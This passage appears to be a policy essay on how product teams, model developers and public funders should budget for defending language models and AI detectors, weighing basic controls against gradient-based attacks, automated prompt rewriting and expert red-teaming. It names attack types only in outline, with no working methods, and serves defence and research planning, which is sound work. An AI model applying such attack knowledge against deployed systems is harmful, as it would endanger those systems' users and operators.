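A product team that builds on someone else's language model usually can't retrain it or see its weights. It will generally get the most for its money by fixing permissions, updating old software, restricting links and images, and limiting what an agent can do without approval. These fixes are all within the team's control and protect against attacks that already happen. The team should test them with handwritten prompts and inexpensive automated tools, including attempts to get around each new control. Paying a specialist to compute attacks makes sense only if the product is valuable, the basic fixes are in place, and an attacker could obtain a similar model.

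A team whose product is itself a detector has more reason than other teams to pay for gradient-based testing, especially if anyone can buy a copy and study it, as with Cylance's malware detector. The team should also try simple changes, since blurring a logo defeated some phishing detectors more often than computed changes did.

A model developer has the weights and can spread the cost of a defence across all its customers, so it can justify worst-case tests that would be wasteful for any single product. It should test with gradient-based attacks, automated prompt rewriting and human experts, because each may find weaknesses that the others miss. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do this work before release, since it can't repair the copies that other people download. But developers shouldn't spend their whole budget on making the model refuse harmful requests. They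 also design the tools and permissions that customers use to build agents, and safer default settings would protect many products whose teams know little about security.

Public research funders have less reason to pay for fixes that companies will make anyway to protect their own customers. They can support work that benefits everyone but no company has enough reason to do alone. For example, independent researchers could test published defences with adaptive attacks and report failures that a seller might prefer not to publicise. Others could develop forensic methods for identifying computed inputs, which would help establish whether real attackers use them. Test sets for attacks that run up a company's costs would fill one of the gaps Iyer and colleagues identified.

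A public funder can wait longer for results than a company can, so it should keep supporting some research on gradient-based attacks. Criminals seldom use these attacks now, which is a reason to limit that research's share of funding. Funders could ask applicants which real systems their work applies to, what access an attacker would need, and how much human time the attack would take. It would be better to require answers only from projects that claim to make current products safer, because theoretical work on why models fail wouldn't always fit these questions.
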